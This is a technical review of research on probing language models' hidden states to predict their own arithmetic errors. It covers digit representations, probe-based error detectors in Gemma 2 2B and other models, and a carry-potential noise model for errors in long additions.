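# Internal signals that predict a language model's own arithmetic errors

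## What is predicted, and where in the model it is read

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. When it adds numbers without a calculator, it is usually right but sometimes makes a mistake. Several research groups have found that the model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each piece of text, differ between right and wrong answers, often before the wrong digit appears. Most of their evidence comes from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters working without tools, so the findings may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

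*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) gives a typical example from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In a word problem, a woman has 758 pounds of flour and buys another 771, 611 and 505 pounds. The model gave the total as 2,745 instead of 2,645. The researchers trained several small classifiers to detect such errors using only the model's activations at the equals sign, just before it writes a result. On a set of similar problems with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the classifiers distinguished right steps from wrong ones with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy.

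### One addition inside a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or groups of digits. It turns each token into a vector, and a series of layers updates these vectors. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In the final step, called the readout, the model uses the last token's final hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest score. It then adds this token to the text and repeats the process.

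It is fairly well known where in a model the answer to a short sum forms. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta that gets about 99 per cent of three-digit additions right in this setting. Yan ran two different sums and overwrote hidden states in one run with those from the other. Up to layer 16, overwriting the last token's state never carried over the other sum's answer, while overwriting the states of all the earlier tokens did so about 99 per cent of the time. From layer 17 on, the pattern reversed completely. Switching off attention from layer 17 upwards also destroyed the model's accuracy, but doing so only from layer 18 upwards did almost no harm. The numbers to be added therefore reach the last token about halfway through the network, and the later layers work out the result there. The depth of this transfer varies. Baeumel,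 Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, located it at layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B but at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B.

What the model has to work out is easiest to see in columns. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, use the sum 123 + 392 + 136 = 651:

| Column | Digits | Raw sum | Carry coming in | Total | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3, 2, 6 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
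| Tens | 2, 9, 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 1, 3, 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The raw sum *r* is the sum of the digits in one column before the carry *c* is added. The answer digit is (*r* + *c*) mod 10, and the carry into the next column is (*r* + *c*)/10 rounded down. Wen and colleagues also define a carry potential, which is the total of all the columns to the right, written as a decimal number. Here it is 1.51 for the hundreds column, and its whole part, 1, is the carry into that column.

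People adding on paper work from right to left, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. Its first digit may therefore depend on a carry from columns whose digits it has not yet written. Sometimes the next column is enough to settle the carry. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so a carry is certain. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the units decide whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) use these two sums in *The Lookahead Limitation* to show why writing from left to right makes addition hard.

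### How tokenizers split numbers

A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines how much of the answer the model has to produce at the equals sign. Gemma gives each digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models and the early Llama models do the same, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits. After "347 + 231 =", Llama 3 has to produce 578 in one step, while Gemma only has to produce 5 and can leave the rest for later steps.

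A probe at the equals sign can therefore decode the whole answer from Llama 3 but can reliably decode only the first digit from Gemma. In their lookahead study, Baeumel and colleagues tried to decode all three digits of the answer just before the model wrote its first token. They succeeded for every digit in Llama 3 8B, but in Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which both write numbers one digit per token, accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24 per cent at every layer. This is why Sun and colleagues use their Gemma probes to predict only the hundreds digit.

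Longer numbers create another difficulty for models with three-digit tokens. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits from the left, as *IGC* (2025) documents, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Which token holds the thousands digit therefore depends on the number's length, and the tokens of two operands with different lengths do not line up. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) first studied how such choices affect arithmetic in frontier models, using commas to force grouping from the right. The effect persisted two years later. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three.

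### Probes and what they decode

A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes a hidden state as input and returns some quantity, such as a digit. Researchers run the model on many sums, store the hidden state from each at one position and one layer, and label it with the quantity. They fit the probe on some of these hidden states and test it on the rest, leaving the model unchanged. The simplest useful probe for digits is logistic regression, which learns one weight vector per digit and returns the digit whose vector best matches the hidden state. Other probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer. Sun and colleagues trained on 70 per cent of 800 sums, tested on the rest, and repeated this at each of Gemma's 26 layers, which shows at what depth the quantity becomes readable. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that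 the model uses it.

The shape of the probe matters because models do not store a number as a single magnitude. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) trained probes that place a digit *t* on a circle, at the point (cos 2π*t*/10, sin 2π*t*/10), with one circle for each decimal place. On numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit 91 per cent of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B. The same method achieved about 70 per cent in base 5, at most 16 per cent in other small bases, and about zero for the number as a whole. Llama 3 has the digit circles even though its tokenizer treats 375 as one unit. When Levy and Geva rotated the tens digit of such a number by half a circle, which should turn 375 into 325, the model produced exactly the intended number in 10 per cent of cases and came close in 50 per cent.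 The model therefore uses the circles, though probably not them alone. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found sine-wave patterns in the vectors that number tokens receive before the first layer. A probe matched to these patterns decoded the value almost perfectly, with OLMo 2 32B the one clear exception.

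Three targets recur in studies of errors. The first is the digit the model is about to write. Probes should predict it well in the last layers, since the readout decodes the same digit from the same vector. The second is the true digit. On sums the model gets right, the two digits are identical, so a probe could score well by predicting the model's digit, and only wrong sums show whether it predicts the true one. The third is whether the two digits match. An error detector can be a single probe trained to predict this directly, or a pair of probes, one for each digit, that flags an error when they disagree.

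The moment of the prediction matters as much as its target:

- After the model has read the question and before it has written anything, a warning could still send the whole sum to a calculator.
- At the equals sign the model is about to commit to its first digit. With a bare prompt such as "347 + 231 =" this is also the end of the question. The two places separate when the model restates the sum or writes out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its result.
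- At each digit of the answer, a probe can follow the calculation column by column. Wen and colleagues do this, and they stop the model at its first wrong digit, so that no hidden state in their data follows an earlier mistake.
- After the answer is complete, a probe can only detect an error, and its use lies in prompting a correction.

Probe results from positions on or after the answer can be misleading. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) places probes at the operands, at the end of the prompt, at several points in the written reasoning and on the answer digits. It warns that a token that already contains the digit being predicted reveals the label, and that a token holding several digits gives one hidden state several labels.

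Most studies report accuracy on balanced data, which has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Others report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The number of false alarms a detector would raise in use also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 319,972 three-digit additions and found 3,329 errors, a base rate of 1.04 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in balanced data.

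### Where the error could arise

A wrong digit does not reveal which part of the calculation failed. Wen and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401. The model wrote 131528 correctly and then a 9, where the true sum has an 8. The digits in that column are 7, 9 and 2, which sum to 18, and everything to their right adds up to 899,060, too little for a carry. The model could have arrived at 9 in four ways: by misreading an operand digit, adding the column up to 19, adding a carry that was not there, or computing the correct 8 internally but reading it out as a 9.

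Misread operands account for some errors, but the proportion differs widely between models. Sun and colleagues decoded the operands' digits as early as layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. Kadlčík and colleagues found that 41 per cent of addition errors in OLMo 2 13B involved a number that their probe could not decode from its token vector, compared with 8 per cent in Llama 3 8B and 1 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The share tended to be higher where the probe fitted the model badly, so part of it may reflect the probe's errors rather than the model's. A small intervention gives firmer evidence that misread operands cause some errors. Adjusting the vectors of four badly decoded numbers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama cut the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent.

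With long numbers, a model can also misalign an operand by one or more columns. Bie and colleagues tested frontier models from 2025 on pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Misalignment made up most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's were carry errors in borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or to 10 and it does not. Together, the two types accounted for 63 per cent of GPT-5's errors, 88 per cent of Claude's and 92 per cent of Gemini's. These counts are based on the written answers alone, but they show that operands and carries were weak points in much larger models too, at least without tools. A version of Gemini that could run code was the only system tested whose accuracy did not fall sharply with length.

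Column sums and carries seem to run on partly separate machinery, so one can fail while the other works. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues identified neurons in Llama 3 8B tied to a single digit of the answer. For example, they copied the activity of the units-digit neurons from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578, aiming to change the answer to 573. Across 200 such pairs, the units digit changed as intended and the other digits stayed the same in 51 per cent of cases. When the sum they copied from carried a one out of the units column, the units digit still changed, but the tens digit mostly did not go up by one.

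A carry that is one too high or too low shifts the answer digit by one. An off-by-one digit indicates a carry error only if the model had the raw sum right, an assumption that Wen and colleagues test separately. Some other errors cannot come from the carry. For example, Levy and Geva give 633 as a typical wrong answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833. The hundreds digits alone add up to 7, and no carry can bring that down to 6.

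The readout is the hardest stage to isolate. If a probe finds the correct digit in the final hidden state but the model writes a different one, the readout seems to have caused the error, provided that the probe did not finish the calculation itself. Kadlčík and colleagues found that two small models gave their chosen token a lower probability when it was wrong. That is consistent with a readout that splits probability between two digits, but the conflict may have begun at any earlier stage.

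Arithmetic can also be divided into stages other than operands, column sums, carry and readout. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) examines very small transformers on sums unlike those they were trained on, and separates failures in layout, failures in the meaning of the carry, failures in reassembling the answer, and carry-dependent errors in the tens digit. An intervention matched to each failure weakened it. Reassembly is a distinct source of error even when the upper digits are already correct, and it has no obvious place among the four stages above.

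## Probes at the equals sign in three-digit addition

Sun and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B on three-digit additions with sums below 1,000. Of the 3,329 errors in their full run, all but one had a wrong hundreds digit, about 66 per cent a wrong tens digit and about 16 per cent a wrong units digit. A probe can therefore cover nearly every error by predicting only the hundreds digit, just before the model writes it.

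The prompt contains two worked examples and asks for the answer in the form x+y=z, so the model repeats both operands before writing an equals sign. The researchers stored the hidden state at that equals sign after each of the 26 layers. They picked 800 sums, 100 for each hundreds digit from 2 to 9 in the model's answers, balanced between right and wrong answers. They fitted each probe on 560 sums and tested it on the other 240. Guessing would get the digit right about one time in eight.

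### Four probes for one digit

The study compares four kinds of probe. In the formulas below, *x* is the hidden state, *ŷ* is the predicted digit, *w* and *W* are learned weights, and the *b* terms are learned constants.

| Probe | Formula | How it arrives at a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | *ŷ* = *w*·*x* + *b* | Rounds one weighted sum to the nearest whole number |
| Circular | *θ* = atan2(*w*₁·*x*, *w*₂·*x*), *ŷ* = 10*θ*/2π | Turns an angle into a digit, at 36 degrees per digit |
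| Logistic regression | *ŷ* = argmaxᵢ (*w*ᵢ·*x*) | Picks the digit whose own weight vector gives the highest score |
| MLP | *ŷ* = argmaxᵢ (*W*₂ᵀ ReLU(*W*₁ᵀ*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂) | Passes *x* through 512 hidden units and picks the highest of ten scores |

Here atan2 gives the angle of a point from its two coordinates, argmax returns the digit with the highest score, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, an angle of 252 degrees represents the digit 7.

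Linear regression did poorly at every layer, while the other three probes worked. It may have done poorly because the model arranges digits in a circle, as Levy and Geva found in other models. Linear regression predicts a digit from the hidden state's position along a single direction, and two different points on a circle can have the same position along that direction. Suppose the digits 2 to 9 lie at 36-degree steps on a perfect circle and the hidden state contains nothing else. The best-fitting linear regression then gives 3.2 for both 2 and 4, and 7.8 for both 7 and 9. After rounding, it is right only for 3, 5, 6 and 8.

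The circular probe avoids this by using two directions, which are enough to recover the angle. Logistic regression also relies on weighted sums, but it avoids the problem because it does not have to arrange the digits in order along a line. It gives each digit its own weight vector, which can point to that digit's place on the circle.

The ring is visible without a trained probe. Sun and colleagues projected the hidden states onto their two main directions of variation and coloured each point by the true hundreds digit. The colours were mixed at layer 15 but formed separate clusters, arranged roughly in a circle, at layer 25.

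### The model's digit and the true digit

The three working probes predict the model's digit more accurately in deeper layers, levelling off at about 92 per cent in the last four or five. Their accuracy for the true digit follows a similar curve and ends above 90 per cent. Because half of the answers in the data are wrong, a probe that always returned the model's digit would get only 50 per cent of the true digits right.

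The model's digit is certainly present in the final hidden state, so the 8 points missing from the 92 per cent score for that digit reflect the limits of probes fitted on 560 sums. A score above 90 per cent for the true digit is therefore close to the best these probes achieve. To reach 90 per cent overall, the truth probe would need to be right on at least 80 per cent of the model's errors, even if it made no mistakes where the model was right.

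Scoring the probe separately on the model's errors would be better than this lower limit. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) does this for a related task, in which seven models counted the items in a list. The probe was right and the model wrong in many cases, but the number of these cases was close to the probe's accuracy multiplied by the model's error rate, as expected if the two were unrelated. That number alone was therefore not evidence of a hidden correct count. Stronger evidence came from testing the probe only on the model's wrong answers, where it scored 85 to 96 per cent. Always guessing the most common true count scored 11 to 26 per cent on the same answers, and a baseline with shuffled labels scored about 7 per cent.

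### Five error detectors

Sun and colleagues use 327 + 471 = 798 to illustrate the comparison of two probes. The tens digits, 2 and 7, add up to 9, one short of a carry. If the model is about to begin its answer with 8, the output probe should return 8 and the truth probe 7. Because the digits differ, the detector flags the sum before the model writes any of the answer. If both probes return 7, the detector does not flag it.

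When the model gets a sum right, both probes should return the same digit, so a mistake by either one usually causes a false alarm. The probes should return different digits when the model gets the sum wrong, and a mistake then hides the error only if it makes them agree.

Three of the five detectors apply this disagreement rule to a pair of probes, which are circular in one detector, logistic in another and MLPs in the third. The researchers train the two probes in each pair separately. This requires no labels marking the model's answers as right or wrong, although the truth probe needs the correct sums. A fourth detector is a single MLP that directly predicts whether the model's digit is right.

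The fifth probe, the joint circular probe, trains two angles together on right-or-wrong labels. Its output is σ(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the model is right. Equal angles give exactly 0.5, which is undecided, and answers that are too high and too low move the output in opposite directions, so the formula is not simply a check of whether two digits agree. Since the labels concern only correctness, the two angles need not correspond to the model's digit and the true digit.

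All five detectors are near chance in the early layers. In the later layers, most exceed 90 per cent and some approach 95 per cent. Correctness is therefore about as easy to predict here as the digits themselves, but it was the hardest of the three to predict when Wen and colleagues probed the individual digits of longer sums.

The test set of 240 sums is too small to establish which detector is best. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* sums is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so an accuracy of 92 per cent has a standard error of 1.75 percentage points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 89 to 95 per cent. For an accuracy of 95 per cent, the interval is about 92 to 98 per cent. The two intervals overlap, although both are far above the 50 per cent baseline.

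The number of worked examples in the prompt also made little difference. With zero, one and two examples, the best detector was correct on 227, 230 and 229 of 240 sums (94.6, 95.8 and 95.4 per cent). These scores are probably slightly too high, because each is the highest of 130 results, from five detectors at 26 layers.

### Whether the probe does the addition itself

A truth probe could succeed in two quite different ways. It could find the correct digit in the hidden state, or it could find the operands there and learn to add them. To test the second possibility, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes to decode the operands at layer 5, with these accuracies in per cent:

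| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 95.0 | 88.3 | 95.0 |
| Second operand | 98.3 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

If the probes' mistakes on the two hundreds digits are independent, both digits can be read correctly at layer 5 in about 93 per cent of sums. A probe that could add would then have most of the information it needed and should predict the true digit well at that layer. But accuracy for the true digit becomes high only in the deeper layers, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that the probes are not simply doing the sum.

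Linear regression failed at every layer, which supports them. If the hidden state represented each operand as a magnitude along a straight line, linear regression could do the addition itself, since adding two weighted sums gives another weighted sum. Its failure suggests that this easiest way to get the answer was unavailable.

Despite the layer-5 test, a probe could still be doing the last part of the calculation itself. By layer 22, the model may have computed the raw sum of the hundreds column and an estimate of the carry, which are 7 and 0 for 327 + 471. A probe there would only have to combine them, which is much easier than adding two three-digit numbers from the layer-5 hidden state. The MLP in particular has ample capacity to learn this, with 512 hidden units and only 560 training sums. A more direct control would train the same probes on the operand digits alone, or on the raw sum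 and carry, and measure how well they predict the true digit.

The paper concludes that its evidence does not fully justify the claim that the probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer. It calls it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, which the readout may fail to decode fully. If so, a wrong answer does not imply that the model calculated the correct result and then wrote down the wrong digit.

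*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later studied correct answers to two-digit addition and multiplication problems, also at the equals sign, in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Every intermediate quantity in these problems depends on the operands, so a probe trained for one quantity can succeed by decoding another. For each quantity, the researchers identified the geometric shape its values formed in the hidden states. They then removed the directions associated with related quantities and fitted the shape again.

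Kumar and colleagues counted the shape as belonging to the quantity itself if the evidence for it became stronger, which happened in only 19 per cent of 1,330 cases. They classed it as inherited from related quantities in the other 81 per cent. This criterion is strict, and the result depends on which related quantities they listed. They left out every sum that the models got wrong, so their results do not show what happens during an error. The results do make it harder to treat a readable true digit as a separate record of the correct answer.

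Balancing the data creates another problem, which the operand test does not address. In the full run, the model got about 95 sums right for every one it got wrong, but the 800 sums contain equal numbers of each, so a wrong sum was about 95 times as likely as a right one to be included. Suppose that on hard sums the hidden state supports two neighbouring digits, say 7 and 8, without indicating which is correct. The model will get some of these sums right by luck, but few of those will be among the 800. Nearly all the undecided cases in the data will then be errors, and a truth probe could do well by returning whichever digit the model did not choose. Ruling this out would require comparing the errors with right answers on equally hard sums.

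*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also gives evidence that some failed additions leave little trace of the correct sum in the hidden states. It tested two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to retrieve two numbers and add them internally, with only filler dots before the answer. It decoded the hidden states directly and examined which number tokens ranked highest.

The operands appeared among the top two tokens more often on failed additions than on successful ones (55 against 34 per cent in DeepSeek V3, and 82 against 72 per cent in Kimi K2). The correct sum appeared there 10 to 16 times more often on successful additions. On the failures, these models had retrieved the operands but, by this measure, had mostly not formed the sum. A trained probe can pick up fainter signals than a ranking of tokens, so the result does not contradict the one from Gemma. It does show that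 a model that makes an arithmetic error has not always computed the correct answer internally.

### Other sums and another model

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mix of 800 additions and 800 subtractions. The probes were about as accurate as on additions alone, so their accuracy does not depend on using a single operation. Another version, with 900 examples and operands from 100 to 99,999, tested probes on the first digit of the answer and also gave strong results.

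The probes gave similar results on Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model whose architecture and training data differ from Gemma's. In the final layers, circular, logistic and MLP probes predicted both the model's digit and the true digit with over 90 per cent accuracy. The error detectors also exceeded 90 per cent. The signal is therefore not peculiar to Gemma, but both models are small, and the experiments did not include multiplication or division.

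### From bare sums to word problems

A detector would be more useful if it worked on sums that a model writes while solving a problem. To test this case, Sun and colleagues selected word problems that needed only addition from GSM8K, a widely used set of school math questions. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn the questions into templates, then filled in new numbers between 100 and 999. Gemma had to write each step of its chain of thought as an equation of the form a+b=c.

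The model followed this format in 83 per cent of steps, and 94.1 per cent of the correctly formatted steps had the right result. It solved only 29.6 per cent of the problems overall, counting formatting errors as failures. The researchers assembled 685 steps from its responses, about half of them correct, and used 80 per cent for training.

The results were somewhat weaker than on bare sums. The MLP and logistic probes predicted the model's digit with about 92 per cent accuracy, but the circular probe reached about 85 per cent. In the best layers, the probes predicted the true digit with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy. The error detectors' accuracy stayed near chance until about layer 15, then rose sharply and levelled off at 80 to 90 per cent. Sun and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text adds noise to the representation of the numbers.

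They then applied the detectors trained on bare sums to these steps without further training. Accuracy was about 85 per cent, nearly the same as for detectors trained on the word problems. They also used a detector trained this way in a trial that re-prompted the model to redo suspect steps.

The transfer result is more convincing than the result from training on the word problems because of how the researchers chose the steps. They took the first incorrect equation in each response, or the first equation if all were correct. Correct steps therefore always came at the start of the calculation, while incorrect ones could come after several additions, when the running total was larger. A detector trained on these steps could learn to use their position or the size of the numbers. A detector trained only on bare sums could not have learned this pattern, although unfamiliar numbers could still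 affect its output.

Sampling error is also larger here. An accuracy of 85 per cent on 137 steps, a fifth of the 685, has a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. Even if the transfer test used all 685 steps, the margin would be nearly 3 points. The data therefore show that much of the signal carries over, but not that the two kinds of training are equally good.

### Free-form reasoning

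The structured steps still resemble the training data, since each one ends in an equation with an equals sign. In a harder test, Sun and colleagues let Gemma reason in its own words, in a numbered list. They used GPT-4.1-mini to extract the operands and results, and read the hidden state at the token just before each result. The probes came from the experiment with operands up to 99,999. Their accuracies in per cent were:

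| Probe | Model's digit | True digit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 64.1 |
| MLP | 85.5 | 69.0 |
| Circular | 66.3 | 49.3 |
| Linear regression | 3.1 | 4.5 |

The error detectors scored between 61 per cent, for the separate circular probes, and 72 per cent, for the single MLP. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Each detector's score comes from its best layer, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

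In free text, the logistic and MLP probes still predict what the model is about to write fairly well, but their accuracy for the true digit falls from above 90 per cent on bare sums to below 70. An MLP with 69 per cent accuracy overall might be right on as few as 38 per cent of the steps that the model got wrong, compared with at least 80 per cent on bare sums. The information about the correct answer may be weaker in free text, or it may take a form that these probes did not learn to detect.

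More general work on number probes makes the second explanation plausible. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decode numbers' values from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B. Probes trained on artificial mathematical expressions worked on similar expressions but not on ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both. These probes decoded the numbers in the input rather than predicting errors. Levy and Geva saw similar partial transfer in Llama 3 8B, where their probes, trained on numerals, decoded number words from "zero" to "fifty" with at most 68.6 per cent accuracy.

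Training error detectors on varied text might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy. But training on a model's written steps does not guarantee a good detector. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained logistic and MLP probes on the average hidden state of each arithmetic step by Llama 3.1 8B and obtained an AUROC of only about 0.54.

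## Carry errors in long sums

The probes on three-digit addition covered only the first digit of the answer. In a longer sum, every digit except the last depends on a carry from columns the model has not yet written, so the model has many more chances to go wrong. Wen and colleagues followed the calculation digit by digit in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. They ran 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and always took the model's highest-scoring token. Most of their results concern the fifth digit from the left and the hidden state after the last layer, which the readout turns into that digit. Of the 705 errors they analysed at this position, 93 per cent were off by one, as a wrong carry would produce.

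### Carry potential

A carry is a whole number, but the columns behind it can clear the threshold comfortably or only just. Carry potential measures this. For the digit at position *p*, counted from the left, it is

*Φ*ₚ = *r*ₚ₊₁/10 + *r*ₚ₊₂/100 + *r*ₚ₊₃/1000 + …

where *r*ₚ₊₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, *r*ₚ₊₂ that of the column after it, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the sum set out in columns earlier, this gives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and so a carry of 1.

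A quicker way to get the same number is to cut each operand off after the hundreds digit, read what remains as a decimal, and add: 0.23 + 0.92 + 0.36 = 1.51. A model that estimated this total as 1.4 or 1.6 would still carry 1. If the true total were 1.01, an equally small error could make the model carry 0 instead.

### The noise model

Wen and colleagues propose that the model does make such an estimate, that the estimate is slightly off, and that the model then rounds it down:

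*Φ̂* = *Φ* + *ε*, *ĉ* = ⌊*Φ̂*⌋

Here *Φ̂* is the model's estimate of the potential, *ĉ* is the carry it uses, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The error *ε* is drawn at random from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, and its standard deviation *σ* is the noise level.

Let *δ* be the part of *Φ* after the decimal point. The model misses a carry if the noise pushes the estimate below the whole number underneath it, which requires *ε* < −*δ*. It adds a false carry if the estimate reaches the next whole number, which requires *ε* ≥ 1 − *δ*. Write *Q*(*z*) for the probability that a bell-curve variable lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. Because the curve is symmetric, the first event has probability *Q*(*δ*/*σ*) and the second *Q*((1 − *δ*)/*σ*). They cannot both happen, so

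P(error) = *Q*(*δ*/*σ*) + *Q*((1 − *δ*)/*σ*)

The risk is 50 per cent when the potential is a whole number. It falls steeply on either side and is nearly flat around its lowest point, halfway between two whole numbers.

To test this, Wen and colleagues grouped digits by carry potential and calculated the rate of off-by-one errors in each group. As expected, the errors were most common near carry potentials of 1 and 2 and rarest near 1.5. The best-fitting curve had a noise level of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80, meaning it accounted for 80 per cent of the variation between groups.

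In the sum 131 + 245 + 322 = 698, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 8, so the potential at the hundreds is 0.98 and there is no carry. At this noise level, an estimate only has to be 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations, too high to produce one. The model would therefore have a probability of *Q*(0.4), or about 34 per cent, of beginning its answer with 7 instead of 6. This figure is only illustrative, because the noise level comes from ten-digit numbers and Wen and colleagues found that the first digit of an answer does not follow the regular pattern.

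More operands make the estimate much noisier. The fitted noise level rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. Putting these values into the formula gives the following risks, in per cent:

| Distance of the potential from a whole number | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 43 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 34 | 42 |
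| 0.10 | 2.3 | 20 | 34 |
| 0.25 | below 0.1 | 1.9 | 16 |
| 0.50 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 4.6 |

With three numbers, most digits are practically safe. With five, no digit is.

The pattern also appeared in two other models adding three numbers, with an R² of about 0.7. The noise level was 0.07 for Gemma 3 4B on ten-digit numbers and 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers. A small transformer trained only to add showed the same bathtub-shaped pattern before its training was complete. However, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that the formula fits worse than a flat line for two-digit multiplication by Qwen3.5-2B.

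### Limits of the formula

The formula has a gap when the potential is just above zero. Its first term gives a risk of up to 50 per cent that the model misses a carry, but the correct carry is already zero, and addition cannot produce a carry of minus one. Wen and colleagues include no special rule for this case. It rarely matters, because with random operands the potential is the sum of three random fractions and falls below 0.05 only about once in 48,000 digits. Their plot also leaves out ranges with little data, so the fit provides almost no evidence about this region.

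The units digit is an exception because it has no columns to its right. Its potential is therefore always zero, and the formula would give every units digit a 50% chance of being wrong. Wen and colleagues plotted the two ends of the answer separately and reported that both deviate from the pattern. They attribute the deviation at the right-hand end to stricter constraints on the digits. Replacing any negative estimate with zero would be a simple fix, since it removes missed carries wherever the true carry is zero. The same problem occurs at the top of the range, because adding three numbers can never produce a carry of 3.

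The formula also seems to predict where errors occur better than how often. Three random fractions add up to within 0.05 of 1 or 2 about 10 per cent of the time. Averaged over all potentials, a noise level of 0.05 gives an error rate of about 4 per cent per digit. A typical sum here has ten digits that depend on a carry, so about two-thirds of the sums should be entirely right. Qwen3-4B got only 28 per cent entirely right on the test set that Wen and colleagues later used to try out corrections.

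Some of the missing errors may be at the ends of the answer, and others may come from a noise distribution with longer tails than a bell curve. The twelve-digit sum in which Qwen3-4B wrote a 9 for an 8 would fit the second explanation. The potential was 0.899, more than 0.1 short of a carry, and the chance of this mistake under the formula is about 2 per cent.

### How far ahead the model looks

In their lookahead study, Baeumel and colleagues explain errors near whole numbers with a simpler rule than estimating a continuous quantity. Under this rule, the model looks only at the next column to decide the carry. If that column settles the carry, the model uses that value. If the carry also depends on columns further right, the model picks one of the two possible values at random. Errors near whole numbers therefore do not by themselves prove that a model estimates a continuous quantity.

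For two numbers, the rule fails only when the next column adds to 9. Baeumel and colleagues tested this with five sets of 100 three-digit sums. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B did well when there was no carry, when the only carry went from the units to the tens, and when the tens produced a carry directly. They struggled with the first digit when the tens added to 9, whether the units carried (246 + 155 = 401) or not (256 + 142 = 398). Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits per token, failed in a similar way on six-digit numbers. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

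Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get 97.4 per cent of first digits right, close to the 97.1 per cent that Gemma achieved without a worked example and the 94.6 per cent that Mistral did. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. In random operands, ten of the 100 equally likely pairs of digits add up to 9. The rule has to guess in those cases and should be wrong in half of them, so it should be right 95 per cent of the time overall. Gemma did better, which suggests that it makes some use of the columns beyond the next one.

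The two explanations make clearly different predictions for sums of three numbers. In 131 + 232 + 322 = 685, the tens add up to 8. Since the units of three numbers can carry up to 2, the tens alone do not determine whether the hundreds receive a carry, and the one-column rule predicts a 50/50 guess. The carry potential is 0.85, three standard deviations below 1 at a noise level of 0.05, so the noise model predicts an error about once in 700 sums. A model that used only the next column would make many errors at carry potentials from 0.8 to almost 1.2. Wen and colleagues fitted much narrower peaks, which imply that Qwen3-4B also uses the second column.

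The rule and the formula could both approximate a single process in which columns have less influence the further right they are. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B are older than Qwen3-4B, and their estimates may be coarser.

### What the probes find at each digit

The noise model concerns a quantity inside the network, but its fit relies only on the digits the model wrote. Wen and colleagues looked for the quantity itself by training probes on the hidden states at the fifth digit, with these results:

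| Target | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Model's digit | 98.81 |
| Raw sum (last digit) | 98.60 |
| Carry coming in | 96.84 |
| True digit | 94.85 |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08 |
| Whether the model's digit is right | 82.41 |

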